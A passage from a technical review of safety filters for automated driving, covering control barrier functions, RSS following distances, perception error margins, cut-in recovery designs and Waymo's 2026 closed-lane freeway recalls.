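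The Nashville results have a related weakness. Gunter and colleagues measured violations with the same car radar that supplied the filter's data. If the radar had consistently read 2 m too long, every real gap would have been 2 m shorter than recorded, and no one could have detected the error from the recordings.

### Noise, delay and missed objects

The time-gap filter's upper bound on acceleration is (vₗ − v)/T + (k/T)(s − T·v). With T = 2 s and k = 0.1 per second, each metre of error in the gap s shifts the bound by 0.05 m/s², and each 1 m/s of error in the leader's speed vₗ shifts it by 0.5 m/s².

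| Error | Permitted acceleration is too high by | Resulting shortfall in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gap reads 2 m too long | 0.1 m/s² | 2 m |
| Leader's speed reads 1 m/s too high | 0.5 m/s² | 10 m |
| Speed reading is 0.3 s old while the leader brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² | About 7 m after 5 s |
| Radar misses the vehicle | No bound remains | No limit |

The speed error reduces the distance so much because the filter corrects slowly, as it did with the braking errors in Nashville. If the measured vₗ is too high by e, h settles at −e/k. Random noise does much less harm than a constant error of the same size because it mostly averages out over the roughly ten seconds h takes to respond.

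A sensing delay matters most in an emergency. An old reading is nearly correct while the car ahead holds its speed, but becomes wrong as soon as that car brakes. Designers can bound this error if they know the longest delay and the hardest braking to expect.

A bound on measurement error does not cover a missed vehicle, because the filter has no constraint to adjust for it. Misclassification can have the same effect, for instance if the software mistakes a stationary lorry for an overhead sign and discards it. In set-based verification, a wrong label may also lead the filter to assume the wrong limits on how an object can move. False detections are dangerous too. If the software detected a stationary vehicle 60 m ahead that wasn't there, the filter would brake as hard as it could, regardless of what was following.

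### Margins for measurement error

For errors with a known bound, designers can add a margin to the barrier condition. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out how large it must be. Applied to the time gap, with errors of at most Eₛ in the gap and Eᵥ in the leader's speed, their approach gives

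vₗ − v − T·u ≥ −k·h + Eᵥ + k·Eₛ,

where every quantity is the measured one. Bounds of 2 m and 1 m/s lower the permitted acceleration by 0.6 m/s². If the measurements happen to be exact, the car then follows at 72 m instead of 60 m at 30 m/s.

Steering needs a further margin because uncertainty about the car's heading makes the effect of turning the wheels uncertain. Larger steering commands increase this uncertainty, so the margin grows with the size of the command.

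Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. Their proof assumes that each measurement corresponds to only one state. This is false on a road, where a camera behind a lorry records the same image whether or not there is a stopped car in front of the lorry.

Large errors cause trouble even when the bound on them is correct. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared two types of filter. Filters that evaluate the condition at the estimated state and add a margin tended to allow collisions as the errors grew. Filters that look for an action that is safe in every state the measurement allows can get stuck in front of an obstacle, because avoiding it requires going left from some of the possible positions and right from others.

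Their compromise splits dh/dt into a part the action cannot change and a part it can. The filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the first part but uses the estimate for the second. This is not always safe, but a quick calculation afterwards can confirm that a particular action is safe. They also trained a neural network to supply a smaller margin, which is faster to compute but has no guarantee.

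In 1,000 simulated flights past an obstacle, with position errors of up to 0.3 m, a quadrotor crashed 17.7% of the time with an ordinary CBF filter and never with either of the new filters. An existing filter from the second family also had no crashes, but it took 45 milliseconds per step, compared with 2.3 milliseconds for the compromise and 0.6 for the network.

The team then ran the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated its distance travelled by up to 18%, and deliberately added a 15 cm error. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten with the ordinary CBF. Ten trials are too few to show much by themselves. The obstacles were also stationary and in known positions, and the team had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the added error.

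### Error bounds calibrated on data

Conformal prediction uses data to estimate an error bound for a neural network that processes camera images, since nobody can derive such a bound on paper. Engineers compare the network's output with a trusted reference in, say, 999 cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same source, the chance that its error exceeds the 990th is at most 1%. The filter can then use the 990th error as its margin.

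The method requires no understanding of how the network works, but a 1% failure rate is high for a car. At 20 measurements a second, it allows an average of 720 errors an hour that exceed the bound. These would probably come in runs, since a scene that causes a large error in one frame is likely to cause another in the next. The 1% is also an average over all conditions, so the bound might almost always hold in sunshine but often fail in spray.

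*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a bound on perception error that varies with the state. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adapts the bound to the formation of a group of robots and passes it to a control barrier function (CBF) filter. Both methods need calibration data that resemble the conditions the system will encounter. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses measurements unlike the training data, for which a fixed bound may not hold.

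None of this covers an object that the network fails to report. Engineers can calibrate the distance error only for vehicles that the network has found.

### Hidden objects

Designers can handle hidden objects by treating space as occupied until the sensors show it is free. Hsu and colleagues prove a simple version for a robot among stationary obstacles. The filter allows an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within space it already knows to be free. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s² and sees 60 m of clear road, this limits the speed to √(2·5·60) = 24.5 m/s, or 55 miles per hour.

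Hsu and colleagues describe a method by Koschi and Althoff that extends set-based prediction to hidden vehicles, which may also be moving, so the guarantee again depends on assumptions about how others drive. Most such methods plan as though the car will never see anything new, which makes them cautious. A filter by Zhang and Fisac accounts for what the car will see later, so it lets the car approach a blind spot if the car would see anything hidden there in time to avoid it.

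These methods require perception never to report occupied space as free, instead of requiring it to find every object. The new requirement is easier to state and test, but a sensor can still fail to meet it.

### When the filter and the policy share their perception

If the policy and the filter use the same perception software, neither can account for a vehicle that the software misses. The policy proposes to keep going, and the filter finds no constraint against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault defeats two safeguards at once. The filter still protects the car from bad decisions about objects that the software has detected.

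Suppose the policy's perception and the filter's each miss one vehicle in 10,000. Both miss the same vehicle once in 100 million if their misses are independent, and once in 10,000 if they share all their perception. With separate sensors, the rate falls somewhere in between, because fog or heavy spray can affect cameras and lidar together. If 1% of the policy's misses have a cause that also makes the filter miss the vehicle, the joint rate is about one in a million, a hundred times the rate for independent misses.

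Sensor noise can also make the policy more dangerous while degrading the filter's information. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, added random noise to the simulated lidar readings of several learned policies. One policy's average penalty for crashing or leaving the road rose from about 2 to over 10 with fairly little noise. An otherwise similar policy that received a forecast of how soon it might crash stayed below 3. These policies had no filter, and the team did not test realistic faults such as those caused by rain.

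*Perception Simplex* (2022) proposes a separate detector for the safety layer. A learned system drives the car, while the safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm that engineers can analyse. If the algorithm finds a dangerous obstacle that the learned system has missed, the safety layer takes over and stops the car. The analysis guarantees detection of any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

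y ≥ c·x + b,

where c and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee leads to a maximum safe speed.

The height threshold could be a serious limit on a highway, because it rises with distance and a faster car must detect obstacles from further away. The guarantee might cover a strip of tyre lying flat only when the car is too close to stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes two more limits of the original design, which detects obstacles without identifying them and can respond only with a full stop.

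### Filters that work from images

Some filters skip the list of objects and judge safety directly from images. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (Yang and Sibai, 2024) was an early attempt that used four general-purpose vision models. Yang and Sibai trained filters on the models' outputs without retraining the models themselves. The data were recordings of accidents in the CARLA simulator from six cameras on the car. The filters only classified recorded actions as safe or unsafe and never controlled a car.

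The best CBF-type filter recognised 54% of the unsafe actions and accepted 87% of the safe ones. The most sensitive version of a method that learned to classify actions directly as safe or unsafe recognised 92% of the unsafe actions but accepted only 27% of the safe ones, so it would have interfered most of the time.

CBF-type filters that received the exact position and speed of every vehicle did no better than those relying on vision, catching at most 53% of unsafe actions, so vision was not the main problem. Yang and Sibai blame the learned equations of motion, which gave the action so little weight that the barrier condition depended almost entirely on the state. The labels were also questionable, because Yang and Sibai marked the states in the last half second before a crash as safe and only the actions as unsafe, though they admit that a crash may already have been unavoidable by then.

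*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, November 2025) filters a policy that controls a real robot arm from camera images. One network, the encoder, compresses the images into a list of numbers called a latent state, and another predicts how each action would change it. A third learns to score latent states from images that people have labeled as failures or not. The team then uses reinforcement learning to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value V for the latent state. While the robot is moving, the filter tests thousands of candidate actions in about 10 milliseconds and uses one close to the policy's that keeps V from falling too fast.

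Earlier filters of this kind could only switch between the policy and a backup. Their scores jumped at the edge of failure, so they gave little warning. They were also trained mostly on cautious actions, which made their values unreliable for the actions a policy would propose. Nakamura and colleagues smoothed the scores and trained on a mixture of both kinds of action.

The first test of the filter used a simulated car that moved at constant speed past two round obstacles and could only steer. Over 100 runs, the filter raised the share without a collision from 41% to 100%. In another test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any, with 60 trials for each method. Without a filter, the arm succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled sweets in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm often failed to lift the bag, so the success rate was still 38%.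 The new filter also prevented every spill and raised the success rate to 80%.

This is an advance for tasks whose rules are hard to write as equations, but it is very far from highway driving. The bag was the only thing that could move unexpectedly, and the arm could stop at any moment without danger. Sixty trials without a spill show with 95% confidence only that the spill rate is below about 5%. Training also needs examples of failure, which are much easier to collect by spilling sweets than from motorway crashes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the learned parts prevent a formal guarantee. The filter and the policy also use the same camera images, so anything missing from the images is hidden from both.

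An encoder can lose an obstacle that is clearly visible in the camera image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that unsafe behaviour can result when the latent state leaves out something the safety constraint depends on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares a filter that uses the planner's latent state with one that has its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. In the planner's latent state, nearly every safe situation was grouped with a dangerous one, so a filter had to accept or refuse both. With both filters set to miss the same share of hazards, the one with its own encoder refused about half as many safe actions. This is a good reason to give the filter its own encoder, although a dirty lens would still affect both encoders.

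### Unknown objects and the limits of proof

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2024 exchange about provably safe self-driving cars that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Dietterich considers one kind of uncertainty, random variation among familiar cases, a solved problem. The other kind comes from things unlike anything in the training data. The car can be cautious about a strange object only if its internal representation separates unfamiliar things from familiar ones. If the encoder gives a strange object the same latent state as an empty road, no later calculation on that state can tell them apart. Nobody can guarantee that this will never happen, because nobody can list the unknown objects in advance.

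In reply to Dietterich, the proposer accepted this as a general claim but said that the proposal aimed only to show that a car would not cause accidents under stated assumptions about its sensors and other road users. The proposer compared this with proving that a program has no memory errors, which rules out a whole class of attacks even though it won't stop someone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich suggested calling the approach "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions.

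The two positions are compatible. The lidar detector replaces the assumption that a network recognises every dangerous object with a narrower one, that anything above a certain height reflects enough laser light to be detected. The car can then stop for a mattress without recognising it as a mattress, or even as something unfamiliar. Engineers can test the narrower assumption with mattresses, ladders and dark clothing, though they still cannot test every object. A car that stops for anything solid-looking may also brake for a cloud of exhaust steam, and making it ignore steam brings back the problem of recognition.

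## Assumptions about other road users

To predict what will happen over the next few seconds, a filter needs an assumption about how other people will drive, even if its sensors show exactly where every vehicle is now. Its guarantee holds only while other drivers behave as assumed.

### From constant speed to the worst case

The least cautious assumption is that every vehicle will keep its present speed and lane. A car travelling at the same speed as its leader then needs no gap, because the distance between them never changes. The assumption fails when the leader brakes hard. A car that takes half a second to respond at 30 m/s needs 15 m more to stop than a leader with equally good brakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff, 2023) reviews earlier learned driving systems and lists one highway system as having no guarantee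 because its safe distance assumed constant velocity.

A learned forecast does better in ordinary traffic. A network trained on recordings can predict that a car drifting towards the lane line is probably about to cross it. If engineers have measured how often the forecast is wrong, the filter can guarantee safety with some probability, as long as the traffic resembles the recordings. Forecasts are likely to be worst for events that are rare in the data, such as a ladder falling off a van.

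A filter that assumes bounded acceleration allows for any braking or acceleration up to a stated limit, without predicting what a driver will do. It therefore covers an emergency stop by the vehicle ahead, but not a collision that stops that vehicle faster than its brakes could. If the filter applies the bound only along each lane, it doesn't cover cut-ins either.

A filter that assumes other drivers obey traffic rules can also allow for lane changes, but only legal ones. It assumes, for example, that merging drivers leave a safe distance and that nobody drives the wrong way. This gives the "legal safety" described earlier. A driver who merges too closely or enters the highway by an exit ramp breaks the assumption.

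The most cautious filter would guard against anything other road users could physically do. Two cars 1.8 m wide in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes have 1.7 m between them, and a car that swerves at 7 m/s² covers that in 0.7 s. The filter could then never let its car drive beside another vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua write in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that forbidding a car from having others on all sides "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

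Researchers often use "worst case" in a narrower sense, to mean that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can in its own lane. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) assumes worst-case behaviour by the lead vehicles in two lanes. The car must keep a safe distance from the leader in its own lane, and from both leaders while it changes lane. Hard braking is the worst thing a leader can do to the car behind it, but a vehicle in the next lane can do more harm by moving sideways. Wang and Althoff show a highway example in which the narrower prediction is adequate over 0.4 s but misses a neighbouring car's real lane change over a full second.

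### The RSS following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, is an attempt to find a workable level of caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the legal duty of care, which they interpret as allowing for reasonable mistakes by others, but not for everything others could do. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

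d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_lead),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car, and v_f, the speed of the front car;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time;
- b_own, the least braking the rear car will apply after that;
- b_lead, the hardest braking the front car will apply.

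The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. When the gap falls below d, the rear car must start braking at b_own or harder within ρ seconds and keep braking until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car, provided the front car does not brake harder than b_lead or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, the theorem prover described earlier, to prove that no collisions occur along the lane.

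Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². If b_own is 4 m/s², the distance is

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m.

If b_own is 8 m/s², the third term falls to 60.1 m and the distance to about 19 m. The time gap is 2.6 s in the first case and 0.6 s in the second. The assumed limit on the leader's braking matters as well:

| Hardest braking by the leader | Distance if b_own = 4 m/s² | Distance if b_own = 8 m/s² |
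|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 19 m |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 30 m |
| Stops instantly | 135 m | 75 m |

The last row treats every lead vehicle as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these values, since a car cannot determine how well the vehicle ahead can brake.

Other drivers tend to merge into a long gap. If a 5 m car merges into the middle of a 79 m gap, it has 37 m on either side and leaves the automated car 42 m short of its required distance. The automated car then drops back, which opens a gap for the next driver. In the first Toyota test, which required 60 m at this speed, cut-ins came about every two minutes. A 19 m gap would leave a merging driver only 7 m on either side, so far fewer would try. But the shorter gap is only long enough if the automated car can brake as hard as the leader. If it manages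 only 6 m/s² when the leader brakes at 8 m/s², it can hit the leader while travelling about 10 m/s faster.

Neither gap is enough if the leader swerves around debris just ahead of it, because the car behind then faces a stationary object and needs roughly the distance in the last row.

When two vehicles drive towards each other, RSS assumes that both drivers brake and that the wrong-way driver brakes harder. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car going the right way brakes at 4 m/s² and the wrong-way driver at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 211 m. A wrong-way driver who hasn't noticed the mistake will not brake, and can hit the other car even after it has stopped. *Safe-by-Construction Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking using Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control* (2023) makes the stronger assumption that the oncoming vehicle is automated and follows the same safety law.

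### Cut-ins as sudden changes of state

The proof that a car stays in its safe set assumes that the state changes continuously. In the time-gap model, the gap s changes at the rate vₗ − v. When another vehicle cuts in, it becomes the new leader, so s and vₗ jump. The barrier function h jumps too, perhaps from 10 m to −40 m, and no limit on dh/dt can prevent that.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-in as a switch between modes. Each mode has its own safe set and an inevitable failure set, the states from which no allowed action can prevent harm. A cut-in can put the car in the new mode's inevitable failure set. Suppose a vehicle doing 10 m/s appears 10 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. To avoid it by braking, the car would have to decelerate at 20²/(2·10) = 20 m/s², about twice what a road car can manage on dry asphalt.

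The only remedy in such a case is to act before the cut-in. Zheng and colleagues compare a reactive planner, which brakes once it detects the cut-in, with a proactive one, whose plan has one branch with the cut-in and one without. Both branches start with the same actions, because the car cannot yet tell whether the cut-in will happen. The car might slow slightly beside a vehicle that is catching up with a slow lorry, so that it could cope if that vehicle moved over. The plan covers only the futures that its designers included, and each extra branch adds computation.

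### Designs that aim at recovery

Many cut-ins leave the car outside its safe set but still able to avoid a collision. An ordinary barrier function may fail to prevent the collision in these cases. *Safe driving with control barrier functions in mixed autonomy traffic* (Gunter and Work, 2022) shows that a time-gap barrier cannot guarantee collision avoidance after a cut-in.

The settings from the Toyota tests illustrate why. Suppose a vehicle doing 20 m/s cuts in 9 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. The filter first brakes at 7.6 m/s² but eases to 4.4 m/s² after one second, when only about 2 m of the gap remains. The car touches the other vehicle just under a second later. Steady braking at 5.6 m/s² would have avoided contact. The filter's condition held throughout, because h = s − T·v can rise as the car slows even while the gap s shrinks to zero.

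Gunter and Work add a second, high-order barrier function that keeps the gap itself positive, and a simple rule for switching between the two. In their numerical experiments, the combination avoided collisions and eventually restored the time gap.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2025), in *Graceful Vehicle Collision Avoidance using a Second-Order Nonlinear Barrier Constraint*, address the same flaw with a single function, the actual gap divided by the required gap:

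h_g = D/(D₀ + T·v), with dh_g/dt ≥ α·(1/h_g − 1).

Here D is the gap, D₀ the minimum gap at standstill, and α a positive constant. The car has its full safe distance when h_g is 1 or more, and collides when h_g reaches zero. As h_g approaches zero, the right-hand side grows without limit, so the filter requires harder and harder braking.

In Moon and colleagues' first example, a vehicle cuts in 10 m ahead at 10 m/s. The car crashed with the ordinary filter but not with the new one. However, the simulation put no limit on braking, and a real car would have crashed with either. A later simulation with a braking limit had the car doing 26.8 m/s when a vehicle cut in 15 m ahead at 17 m/s. If that vehicle holds its speed, steady braking of only 3.2 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. The filter avoided one both when the other vehicle later sped up and when it slowed down. But this version can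 violate its barrier condition for a penalty, and Moon and colleagues left the proof of the basic method to a later paper.

Other designs control how long recovery takes. Chen, Cassandras and colleagues (2026), in *Exact-Time Safety Recovery using Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions with Optimal Barrier Tracking*, choose a curve γ(t) that rises from the initial value of h to zero at a set time, and make h follow it exactly. For the time gap, this means choosing u so that

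vₗ − v − T·u = dγ/dt.

If a vehicle cuts in 30 m ahead of the car and both are travelling at 30 m/s, h starts at −30 m. A straight-line recovery over ten seconds begins with braking of 1.5 m/s². The Toyota filter begins with the same braking but would still be 11 m short after ten seconds. The designers can adjust the curve to suit the input limits, but no curve will work if the brakes are too weak. The team tested the method on connected automated vehicles in a simulated roundabout.

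### A learned planner in recorded traffic

*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) built recovery into a filter for a policy that learned to steer and accelerate on highways by reinforcement learning. Every 0.04 s, the filter makes worst-case assumptions about the other vehicles and solves a quadratic program for the safe action closest to the policy's. The constraints cover the distances ahead and behind, the road or lane edges, the speed limit and tyre grip. The car may change lane only if it would be a safe distance from the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane.

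An illegal cut-in can leave this program without a solution. The filter then relaxes it in two ways. It no longer requires a full safe distance to the vehicle behind, only that the car and that vehicle don't collide. It also lets the car take more than the usual one time step to return to the safe set if a constraint is already broken, with a penalty for taking longer so that the car still recovers quickly.

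Wang divided the highD dataset, 16.5 hours of drone recordings from six places on German highways, into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds. In each scenario, the policy took the place of one recorded vehicle and tried to reach that vehicle's final position. Wang trained the policies on 70% of the scenarios and tested them on the remaining 30% and in SUMO, a traffic simulator in which other vehicles respond to the policy's car.

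| Test | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, policy trained without filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.4% |
| Recorded traffic, policy trained with filter | 0% | 0% | 93.2% |
| SUMO, policy trained without filter | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.0% |
| SUMO, policy trained with filter | 0% | 0% | 68.8% |

The filtered policy had no accidents during training either, while the other policy was still crashing in about 5% of scenarios by the end. But the safe distance was lenient, because Wang assumed zero reaction time and equal braking for both vehicles. A car travelling at the same speed as the one ahead therefore needed no gap. The 900 test scenarios in recorded traffic also covered at most ten hours of driving.

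Wang and Althoff's 2023 study replaced the barrier functions with prediction sets computed online. It extended *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020), which had used such sets to check a policy's lane changes. In the later study, the policy proposes a two-second trajectory. For each nearby vehicle, the filter computes three sets of possible positions: those the vehicle can reach within acceleration limits, those that lane and speed rules allow, and those that keep a safe distance from the policy's car. The filter plans around the positions in all three sets. If a driver breaks a rule, the filter changes or drops the corresponding assumption while the violation lasts.

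The filter then looks for the trajectory closest to the policy's that avoids these positions and ends in a safe set. If it finds none, the car continues along its last safe trajectory, and when that runs out, an emergency planner applies full braking or full acceleration. The policy again caused no collisions during training with this filter. When Wang and Althoff fed random actions to both filters, the barrier version became less safe as they lengthened its planning horizon, while the set-based version caused no accidents at any horizon.

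The random-action test also gives a rough measure of how well such rules fit real traffic. The safe distance has the same form as the RSS distance, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. In 16.5% of 2,816 recorded scenarios, the filter found no safe plan along the lane from the starting position. It may have missed some safe plans, because it simplifies the safe set to speed up the search. But the result suggests that human drivers often put themselves in positions that such a filter would not allow.

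Another 11.5% of the scenarios ended in collisions that Wang and Althoff attribute to other vehicles. The recorded vehicles could not react, so some may have hit a slow car that a human driver would have avoided. Whether a filter should aim only to avoid blame is a separate question. The computation was also too slow for use on the road, taking 473 milliseconds on average when the car was supposed to replan every 400. Wang and Althoff expect that removing the Python parts would make it faster.

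### When other drivers react

A filter with a fixed forecast assumes that other drivers will continue regardless of what the car does, as vehicles in recorded traffic do. This can make merging appear impossible. Suppose the vehicles in the target lane are travelling at 30 m/s with 60 m between them. A 5 m car that needs 79 m both ahead and behind must find a gap of 163 m, so it waits indefinitely. Human drivers can merge in such traffic partly because the driver behind slows down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule requiring a gap large enough for everyone else to continue uninterrupted, because a car that followed it would block traffic.

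In Wang's SUMO tests, the filtered policy reached its goal in only 69% of scenarios, which may partly reflect this caution. A version trained with a penalty for needing corrections reached its goal in 82%, still without a collision, so the filter's constraints did not cause all of the caution.

If the filter assumes that other drivers will make room for the car to merge, its guarantee fails when one of them doesn't. A safer approach is for the car to signal, adjust its speed and wait for a gap, while keeping a plan for staying in its lane. If the other driver doesn't cooperate, the car can't complete the merge but remains safe.

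Some researchers include other drivers' reactions in the filter. *Safety-Critical Traffic Control* (2023) uses barrier functions to keep an automated car safe relative to the vehicle ahead and the human drivers behind it. In *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, the car changes its behaviour to influence a human driver, using knowledge of how people respond. Responses vary between people, and the same person may yield one day and speed up the next. Chen and Cassandras (2025) avoid this problem in a simpler setting, a single-lane roundabout, by choosing a safe merging order without knowing how the human drivers will behave.

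## What the safety constraint leaves out

A filter enforces only the condition its designers wrote down, even with exact equations, perfect sensors and a correct forecast of every other driver. To let a computer check that condition many times a second, the designers reduce safe driving to a few inequalities, and each simplification omits part of what safe driving involves.

| Reduction | What it loses |
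|---|---|
| One vehicle ahead | The stationary queue that vehicle may swerve around, and everything alongside |
| A straight lane | On a bend, which vehicle is really ahead |
| Cars drawn as circles or ellipses | Corners and overhanging loads, or usable road if the shapes are too big |
| A fixed time gap | Differences in speed, grip and braking |
| Fixed road edges | Cones, closed lanes and temporary lanes |
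| No traffic behind | The danger of braking |

On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a line drawn straight ahead from the car is 3.6 m, or about one lane's width, off the centre of the car's lane after 60 m. A filter that takes the nearest vehicle on that line as the leader could keep the car 2 s behind a vehicle in the next lane while the car closes on one in its own lane.

The shape that a filter uses to represent a car can be too large or too small. The smallest circle that covers a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide has a radius of 2.4 m. Two such circles overlap when the cars are side by side in 3.5 m lanes, so the filter would never let one car pass another. Xu and colleagues used three smaller circles along each car, which leaves a gap of 1.2 m between the two sets of circles. An ellipse exactly as long and wide as the car fits more closely, but it leaves out the corners, which are often the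 first parts to touch.

If the shapes are too large, the constraint becomes too strict and the filter intervenes when it doesn't need to. On a highway, these unnecessary interventions can themselves be dangerous.

### Braking for a cardboard box

Suppose a car and a lorry are both travelling at 25 m/s (56 miles per hour), with the lorry 20 m behind, when an empty cardboard box lands 60 m ahead of the car. If the filter treats every object as an obstacle, it has to stop the car within 60 m, which requires braking steadily at 5.2 m/s². The lorry driver responds after 1.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s². About 3.3 s after the car began to brake, the lorry runs into it at a closing speed of 8 m/s. The car stayed in the safe set throughout, even though it was hit while braking for a box that would have done no damage.

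With the same lorry behind it, the car could have braked at up to about 3.9 m/s² without the lorry hitting it. It would then have reached the box at 12.5 m/s. That speed is fine for hitting a box but not an engine block, so the right amount of braking depends on what the object is.

Designers can add a constraint for the vehicle behind, as Wang did in the highway filter tested on German traffic recordings. This constraint limits how hard the car may brake, while the obstacle ahead determines how hard it must brake, and sometimes no action satisfies both. Somebody then has to decide which constraint to relax, which means comparing the harm from two possible collisions, not just checking whether one will happen. A car with a lorry close behind can also leave extra room in front so it rarely needs to brake hard. The extra room helps when the vehicle ahead slows down, but not when something falls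 off that vehicle.

### Stopping in a live lane

Predictive and set-based filters need a final state in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, and their designers usually choose a standstill. A stationary car satisfies a constraint on its own movements because it can't drive into anything, but on a highway, other vehicles approaching at 30 m/s can still hit it.

A driver travelling at 30 m/s who responds in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If the driver is following a van 2 s ahead, and the van swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, only 60 m remain. The driver covers 45 m before braking and hits the car at about 27 m/s. In a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, a car stopped for ten minutes forces 250 drivers to brake or change lanes.

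Hess and colleagues explain that industrial safety standards require an automated system to detect when it is approaching the edge of its operational design domain and to start a fallback that reaches a "minimal risk condition". "Minimal" is relative to the other available options, and stopping in the lane may be the worst of them if the shoulder is free.

A filter could instead require every plan to end on the shoulder. From the far lane of a three-lane road, getting there might take 15 s, and by then the worst-case prediction of where other vehicles could be would cover the whole road. There may also be no shoulder on bridges or in roadworks. A reasonable compromise is to try to reach the shoulder and keep the in-lane stop as a last resort, though the proof would then cover only the in-lane stop.

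Forbidding stops in live lanes would also be wrong, because a car sometimes should stop for a hazard ahead. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping.

### Free road in a closed lane

A closed lane is often the emptiest part of a highway. If the nearest vehicle in that lane is 250 m ahead and moving at the same speed, the time-gap filter would let a car doing 30 m/s accelerate at up to 9.5 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage. If a worker then steps out from behind a parked truck 30 m ahead, a car braking at 8 m/s² is still doing about 20 m/s when it reaches the worker.

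Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly entered such lanes in 2026. Waymo intended its June software update to correct both faults it had named after the spring events. According to NHTSA's record of that recall, the update improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them more appropriately against other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

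Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Eleven in 40 days is close to the thirteen that Waymo listed for 38 days in spring. Nobody has published how many freeway closures the cars passed in either period, so we can't tell from the two counts whether the update helped, but there is little sign of a large improvement.

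California's freeway restriction took effect on 11 November. A spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" dating from May (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

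Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The recall for closed lanes covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had not finished a remedy by the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The public record does not show which component failed in November, or that a barrier filter was involved. In the July filing, the field for the cause of the defect is blank. The events are therefore not evidence against any particular filter design, but they do show that a car can avoid every collision and still be somewhere it must not be. The car that tried to get around the highway patrol on Interstate 280 is another example. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder, which was also free road.

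A filter could treat a closed lane as a wall. This would require little new math, because the filter already keeps the car away from road edges. But roadworks often direct traffic across a solid line or onto the shoulder, and a wall in the wrong place would block the only legal route. The filter should also let the car cross the wall in an emergency, since it may need to swerve between the cones to avoid a crash. Waymo's July filing describes cars that may have given such hazards too much priority, so how a filter ranks hazards matters as well as whether it detects them.

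### Four meanings of "safe"

Most of the filters described so far define safety as the absence of collisions. This condition is easy to write as an inequality, but no car can guarantee it, because another driver can always hit the car. The definition also treats a near miss as fully safe.

A second definition of safety requires only that the car never cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS on this definition and intended it as a minimum standard for every self-driving car. The definition makes a guarantee possible in ordinary traffic, but it requires a way to determine who caused a collision.

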